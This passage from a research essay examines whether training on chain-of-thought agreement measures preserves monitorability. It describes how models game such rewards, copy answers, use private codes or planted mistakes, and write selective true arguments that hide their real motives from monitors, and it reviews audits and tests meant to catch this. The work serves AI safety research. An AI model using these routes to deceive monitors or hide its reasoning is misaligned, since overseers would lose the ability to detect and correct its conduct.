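Baker and colleagues themselves suggest that developers might add proxies for faithfulness or legibility to training to improve monitorability, or supervise only part of the chain. Anwar and colleagues go further, arguing that the fragility of monitorability under optimization pressure "need not be inevitable". *Monitorability Is Trainable*, their later paper, presents a method that they say needs neither labels nor a monitor, and so avoids training against a monitor. The model loses no reward for mentioning any topic, so it has no incentive to leave a particular one out. Jia and colleagues' interventions are even further from what the advice warns about, because they add no reward for the reasoning text.

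Leaving the chain alone is also risky, because it can become less informative on its own. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) traces a loss of monitorability to flaws in the reward. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two rough indicators, how much a model can do without a chain and how well it can control what the chain contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increased what models could do without a chain, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over it. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they scale.

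The UK AI Security Institute has tracked related properties in its tests of frontier models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. This request is milder than a ban and would allow a method that improves monitorability.

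The first objection is that a model can game an agreement measure just as it can game a monitor. *Beyond Correctness* rewarded a model from the start of training for grounding its reasoning in retrieved evidence, and the model learned to exploit the reward and ended up less accurate. Weighting the faithfulness rewards above 0.05 also hurt performance. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave vision-language models credit for a correct answer only when a consistent chain of thought supported it. The models settled on easy strategies, such as following a correct caption or line of reasoning supplied in the prompt, and did not learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

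Both failures differ from the concealment that Baker and colleagues found. The models earned the reward with little effort, but there is no sign that they hid misconduct to do it. Provided that models lose no reward for disclosure, these results are more a reason to expect an agreement term to disappoint than to think it dangerous.

That condition is the weak point of the case. A production run combines many rewards, and some of them penalize conduct that an honest chain of thought would reveal. In Drori and colleagues' third setting, penalizing mentions of a hint in the output was enough to remove them from the chain of thought. The accidents at Google and Anthropic show that developers do not always know what text their rewards are computed from. An agreement term is easiest to defend when it is applied in a separate training stage without those other rewards, as in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

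Training on an agreement measure also makes it unreliable as a test. Redwood warns that this applies to safety evaluations in general, since a good score can mislead once training has optimized the property being measured, even by accident. Baker and colleagues mention that unsupervised measures of faithfulness could also be used to detect when chains begin to hide things during a training run, a signal their own experiment needed. A developer with only one reliable measure would have to choose between training on it and keeping it to check whether the chains can still be trusted.

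## How agreement can rise while the reasoning stays unreadable

An agreement measure is a proxy for whether a reader can tell from the text why the model did what it did. By Goodhart's law, such a proxy tends to become less useful once people optimize it. The table lists the main cases. Their accuracy losses are measured against different baselines, so they show whether a method reduced accuracy substantially in its own setting but can't be used to rank the methods.

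| Method and readable text | How the readable-only output is computed | Reader | Where the gradient or reward goes | Cost in accuracy | Observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2R: selected words | A predictor reads only those words | Trained alongside | Selector learns through the full-text predictor | At most 0.4 points (palate) | Stuck on the wrong sentence after long skewed training |
| Side-channel penalty: named concepts | The side channel gets a value unrelated to the image | The model's own label predictor | Everything except the concept predictor | 0.2 points (faces) | Simple predictors lost either accuracy or agreement |
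| Markovian training: chain | The question is deleted | Same model | Writing and answering | 3.6 points on average, 13 on MMLU | Copied questions, answers stated early |
| CoT Gradient: chain | Not computed in training | Same model, question visible | Only through the chain's positions | None on mathematics without hints | Chain shows the cheat but calls it a correction |
| Predictability reward: chain | Own chain compared with 15 others, prompt visible | Same model | Chain and answer | 5 to 11 points below training on genuine success | One run that the monitor could not read |
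| CSR: chain | The answer is taken after a broken step | Same model | Answers after both chains | 0.8 points (GSM8K) | Follows a broken step that the question contradicts |
| Counterfactual simulation: chain and answer | An outside model predicts the answer to a changed question | Separate model | Chain and answer | – | Little gain on cues against an option |
| Loan summaries | The model decides from the summary alone | Same model | Both steps; with MONA, no decision reward for the writer | With MONA, reward returns to about 0.4 | Nationality conveyed through tone |
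| Programs | An interpreter runs the code | Interpreter | No training | 9 points gained on GSM8K, 9.5 lost on StrategyQA | Wrong reasons beside right answers |

Data from Anwar and colleagues, who tracked their predictability score and the monitor's accuracy through training, bear directly on Goodhart's law. With only the task and monitor rewards, the two fell together, with rank correlations of 0.93 on MBPP and 0.87 on BigMath. When the score was part of the reward, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.04. On Lean4, the same change took the correlation from −0.10 to −0.42. Anwar and colleagues count the weaker link as a success, since the chains stayed informative under pressure from the monitor. But a developer watching the score in the runs that rewarded it would have learned little about how well the monitor was doing. Part of the drop may have occurred because accuracy stayed high, which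 left little variation for the score to correlate with.

### Answer copying

Training rewards copying when the objective compares outputs on the original question and the text may contain the output. Nearly every method in the table that reads a chain meets both conditions. *EKLAV* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a related kind of training. It trains a small model on a larger model's reasoning but applies the loss only to the answer. When the task is to rank tables, the larger model's reasoning typically ends by stating the ranking, so good performance in training can't show whether the small model reasons towards the answer or just finds it in the text.

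Anwar and colleagues conjecture that copying is not a stable solution, because the output is not yet determined when the model writes its chain. Their Lean4 runs weaken this argument. A model can determine the output by drafting it in the chain, and more than half of the chains in those runs contained the complete answer. The chains were 5.1 times as long as those from training on genuine success, and still 4.1 times as long after the researchers deleted the copied passages, so copies account for only a minority of the extra text.

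One remedy is to delete stated answers before computing the agreement term. In the exam example, the full model gives option B a probability of 0.9. If the chain argues for D and then adds "the answer is B", deleting that sentence returns the reader's probability for B to 0.2 and the divergence to 1.15 nats. If the chain discloses the professor's remark and the weight it carries, the reader's probability stays near 0.9 without the final sentence, and the divergence stays near zero. The agreement term then distinguishes the two chains, which it fails to do without deletion. The reader must be able to infer the answer from the remaining reasoning, or deletion will also penalize sound derivations. A program that searches for matching text may also miss a reworded answer. Asking about a changed question, as Hase and Potts do, avoids both problems but requires someone to choose the change.

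### Private codes

A code raises the reward only if the reader can learn it, so the danger is greatest where the trained model reads its own text. In the equation task that Anwar and colleagues built to provoke codes, the models reasoned in several languages, as the prompt suggested, but the monitor read those languages without much trouble. Some models used the simpler trick of writing arithmetic mistakes into their reasoning and ignoring them when answering. The monitor relied on the mistakes and predicted a wrong answer.

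An agreement term would penalize this mismatch if it used an outside reader, but the penalty would be close to zero if the model read its own reasoning.

Another remedy is to paraphrase the text before the reader receives it. If a model signals one of four options by choosing between "so" and "therefore" at two points, a paraphraser that picks these words at random returns the reader to 25 percent accuracy. Paraphrasing would do much less against the loan summaries, because their slant is in the meaning, which an accurate paraphrase would preserve. Removing the writer's reward for the decision worked in that case.

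### Flat answers and constant answers

Two pathways also agree when both are uninformative. This is a risk when λ is large and the text cannot easily improve, for instance because the gradient never reaches the writer. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.97 and spreads the rest evenly, but its text contains no information about the answer, so a reader gives each option 0.25. The task loss is 0.03 nats and the divergence from the reader's distribution is 1.22 nats. If the model also guesses evenly, the task loss rises to ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the divergence falls to zero. Guessing gives the lower total loss when λ exceeds about 1.1.

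The informational bypass I(P;A|C) can also be low because the answer rarely varies. It cannot exceed H(A), the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads anything. If an agent sabotages one task in 100 and does the other 99 honestly, the entropy of that choice is 0.056 nats. Even if the text never gives any sign of the sabotage, the average bypass is at most a twentieth of the 1.15 nats in the exam example. This average is therefore a poor guide to rare misconduct, which is what an overseer most wants to find.

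A developer can guard against the first problem by holding the full model's answers close to their starting values, so that agreement has to come from the text. Computing agreement separately on rare or high-stakes outputs helps with the second. Logging the predictability score is also useful, because it is zero for both flat and constant answers, so a score near zero is a reason to look closer.

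### Agreement on familiar inputs only

The statistical guarantee that Debot and Marra attach to their independence score assumes that future inputs resemble the test items. Even if they do, two modes that agree on all 1,000 test items could still disagree on 0.3 percent of future inputs at the usual 95 percent confidence, which is 3,000 cases in a million. Those cases may share whatever feature makes the hidden route useful rather than occur at random.

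The strength of the penalty may not transfer between tasks either. Kalampalikis and colleagues found that models trained with a side-channel dropout rate of 0.1 stopped relying on concepts once roughly 40 percent of the concepts were missing. Models with fewer concepts needed stronger regularization. By analogy, a λ tuned on mathematics, where the text can include every step, may be too weak for tasks that depend on judgement and are harder to put into words.

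The remedy is to train on inputs where the visible reasoning and the prompt conflict, and to vary the source of the conflict. But Hase and Potts's results show a limit to this approach, since their models learned to report cues for an answer but hardly improved at reporting cues against one.

### Why the text was written

Suppose a developer closes all four of these routes. A deeper objection remains, and it can be set out in premises:

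1. An agreement term measures whether the output follows from a given text.
2. The model writes that text with access to the prompt and to its own activations.
3. Several different texts can support the same output, and some of them omit the reason the model favoured it.
4. The agreement term gives the honest text no advantage over a selective one that supports the output equally well.

A model can therefore reason in a way people can't read, write a selective argument that is sufficient to support its answer, and then give that answer. For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two suppliers. Five considerations favour the first and six favour the second, but the agent prefers the first for a reason it does not mention. It writes down only the five, all of them true, and picks the first supplier. A reader who sees only the text picks the same one.

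Let U be the hidden reason, such as a remark in the prompt, C the chain of thought, and A the output. Agreement training pushes I(U;A|C) towards zero, so that U makes no further difference to the output once the chain is fixed. It does not limit how U shaped the chain or how much information the chain carries about U, I(U;C). A bottleneck has the same limitation, as Viteri and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. Tests that edit the reasoning have it too, because deleting the five considerations would change the agent's choice.

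Requiring the model to do all its thinking in text would resolve the objection, but no current model could comply, because reading the prompt and choosing each word both take a lot of computation outside the text. Alternatively, developers could drop the requirement that the text cause the answer, and let the model answer first and explain afterwards. Such an explanation would not misrepresent its role, and a simulator could still test whether it predicts the model's behaviour. But nothing would then constrain the output to match the explanation, and that constraint is the only thing agreement training can offer.

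*Making LLMs Say What They Think* addresses the missing step more directly. It compares the strategy described in a chain of thought with the strategy that interpretability tools detect inside the model, on two-hop questions, hints and integer multiplication. The match was poor in all three language models tested. Rewarding both this match and correct answers improved the match substantially without reducing accuracy. The models changed how they reasoned in some tasks and how they reported their reasoning in others. Either change would help an overseer if the tools are accurate. However, the tools can detect only the strategies they were built to detect, and a model trained against them might learn to score well without reporting its reasoning accurately.

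The best reply to the objection is that a monitor can judge the model's argument on its merits even though the model's motives stay hidden. If the output follows from the text, the model can do only what some readable argument supports. An agent that wants to delete a company's backups has to write a case for deleting them. If every such case looks wrong to a competent monitor, the agent can't act on its hidden motive without the monitor noticing.

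This is enough when the harmful output needs an argument that would not survive scrutiny and the monitor can check that argument against the original input for omissions. It fails when several outputs are defensible and the choice among them matters. Suppose a model screens 1,000 loan applications, of which 200 are borderline, 100 from Welsh applicants and 100 from English ones. It could accept every borderline Welsh applicant and reject every borderline English one, with a reasonable argument each time. A monitor that reads one case at a time would find nothing wrong, but counting the decisions by nationality would expose the pattern.

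The reply also holds only if good rhetoric does not sway the monitor. Agreement training does not improve the monitor's judgement, and it may give the model practice at writing persuasive arguments.

### Where the gradient stops

Many of these methods block part of the training signal, and the connection each one cuts explains why their effects seem contradictory.

In text classifiers, the connection worth cutting is the one from the predictor back to the selector, as in A2R. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) adds a reason why this connection causes trouble. The predictor's weights change smoothly, but the selector rounds its scores to yes or no, so a small change in its weights usually doesn't change the selection. Liu, Niu and colleagues mention cruder ways to weaken the connection, such as training the two networks separately or at different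 learning rates.

For concept models, the cut removes the incentive to hide label information in the concept scores, but leakage can occur without that incentive.

In language models, the equivalent is to train the writer without the reader's reward, as MONA does. Markovian training can't do this because it depends on that reward.

Jia and colleagues cut connections inside a single network. On code repair, when they blocked the signal from the answer back to the question, the model still cheated without disclosing it. CoT Gradient, which preserves the signal from the answer to the chain, produced the most stable disclosure. The best method here therefore strengthened the connection between reader and text, which MONA weakens.

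These results fit together if the signal from reader to writer gives the writer information about what the reader needs to know but also rewards any trick that gets the answer across. Removing the signal makes sense when an overseer can recognize a good text without seeing the outcome, as with a loan summary. On a hard proof, few overseers could say in advance which steps to include, so the writer would lose more in guidance than it gained in honesty.

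A developer may also wrongly believe they have cut off the gradient to the reasoning. *EKLAV* points out that removing the loss from reasoning tokens does not shield them from training. Later answer tokens attend to the reasoning, so the loss on the answer still sends a gradient through those positions.

Jia and colleagues suggest that changes to the update could be combined with changes to the reward, since the two do not conflict in principle. Pairing CoT Gradient with a simulator's reward would be a natural way to test this, because the simulator penalizes copied answers, which are a weakness of CoT Gradient alone.

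### Tests that training has not touched

A developer who trains on an agreement measure needs other tests that no part of the reward resembles. One family of candidates comes from Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They change the chain and record what happens to the probability of the model's original answer:

- Necessity removes the chain.
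- Paraphrasability rewords it.
- Substantivity replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated task.

With p for the original probability and q for the probability after the change, necessity and substantivity are both

score = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

Paraphrasability has the opposite sign, so a negative score means that rewording hurt the answer.

To check the tests, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a known fault. The first received the correct answer in its prompt and learned to write reasoning for it, the second learned to write its reasoning with a codebook, and the third learned to write about an irrelevant problem before answering. As intended, the necessity test detected the first fault, the paraphrasability test the second and the substantivity test the third. But the signal from paraphrasing faded later in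 training, and the second and third versions had trouble staying accurate.

The check on necessity was easy to pass because the first version's prompt still contained the correct answer when the researchers removed the chain, so that version had little need for it. The formula also behaves oddly for confident models. A fall from 0.90 to 0.20 scores 0.88, while a fall from 0.999 to 0.98 scores 0.91, although the second hardly affects the model's output. This resembles the problem that Jia and colleagues found with KL divergence, so raw probabilities are worth reporting next to the score. The agent that listed five true considerations could pass all three tests, so the tests can detect codes and idle text but not selective arguments.

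Held-out cues test motive more directly, because removing a cue reveals its influence on the output, whatever the text contains. The test is stronger when the test cues differ more from the training cues. A new professor with a new opinion is a weak test for a model trained on cues from professors. A better test would hold back a whole type of influence, such as a cue against an option or a fact about the applicant that should not matter. Outside readers should also vary in model family and ability. If they all predict the output from the text, a shared code is unlikely, but if only the strongest reader succeeds, the text may be difficult or coded.

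Redwood Research proposes auditing real misbehaviour by starting from cases a company has already found. Investigators would check whether the chain of thought states the decision to misbehave and the plan for doing it, paying special attention to the largest reasoning steps missing from the text. They would then test whether a weak but trusted monitor detects the misbehaviour. In a harsher version, they would train the model to carry out some of these misbehaviours without revealing them, then test whether it can conceal others.

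Redwood also suggests audits of models with deliberately planted faults, where the investigators know the truth. A full explanation would cover what the model does, when it does it, which training produced it and what motives account for it. According to the objection about selective arguments, an agreement term can't address the motives, so these audits are a particularly suitable test of agreement training. They are also expensive, and Redwood concedes that it may be hard to make a planted fault realistic while still knowing its explanation.

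Its reporting proposal would let outsiders compare training methods. Roughly every six months, companies would publish evidence about the monitorability of all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. One proposed measure compares how much a new method raises a model's abilities without a chain of thought with how much it raises its abilities overall. If agreement training disproportionately raised abilities without a chain of thought, that would be a warning that the model needed its chain of thought less, even though it was supposedly learning to rely on it.

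People disagree about whether such tests should decide which models a company may use. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion about models that reason in activations instead of words, opens with a proposal that companies use a model internally only if it cannot complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even after serious attempts to draw out that ability. Under this proposal, anyone who thinks that training on the chain improves monitoring could prove it. One commenter objects that these tests cover only behaviours people already know to look for, and that a company will be reluctant to fail a model it has just paid to train. The commenter prefers publishing results to setting a pass mark, partly because publishing gives companies less reason to game the tests and allows for experimental tests.
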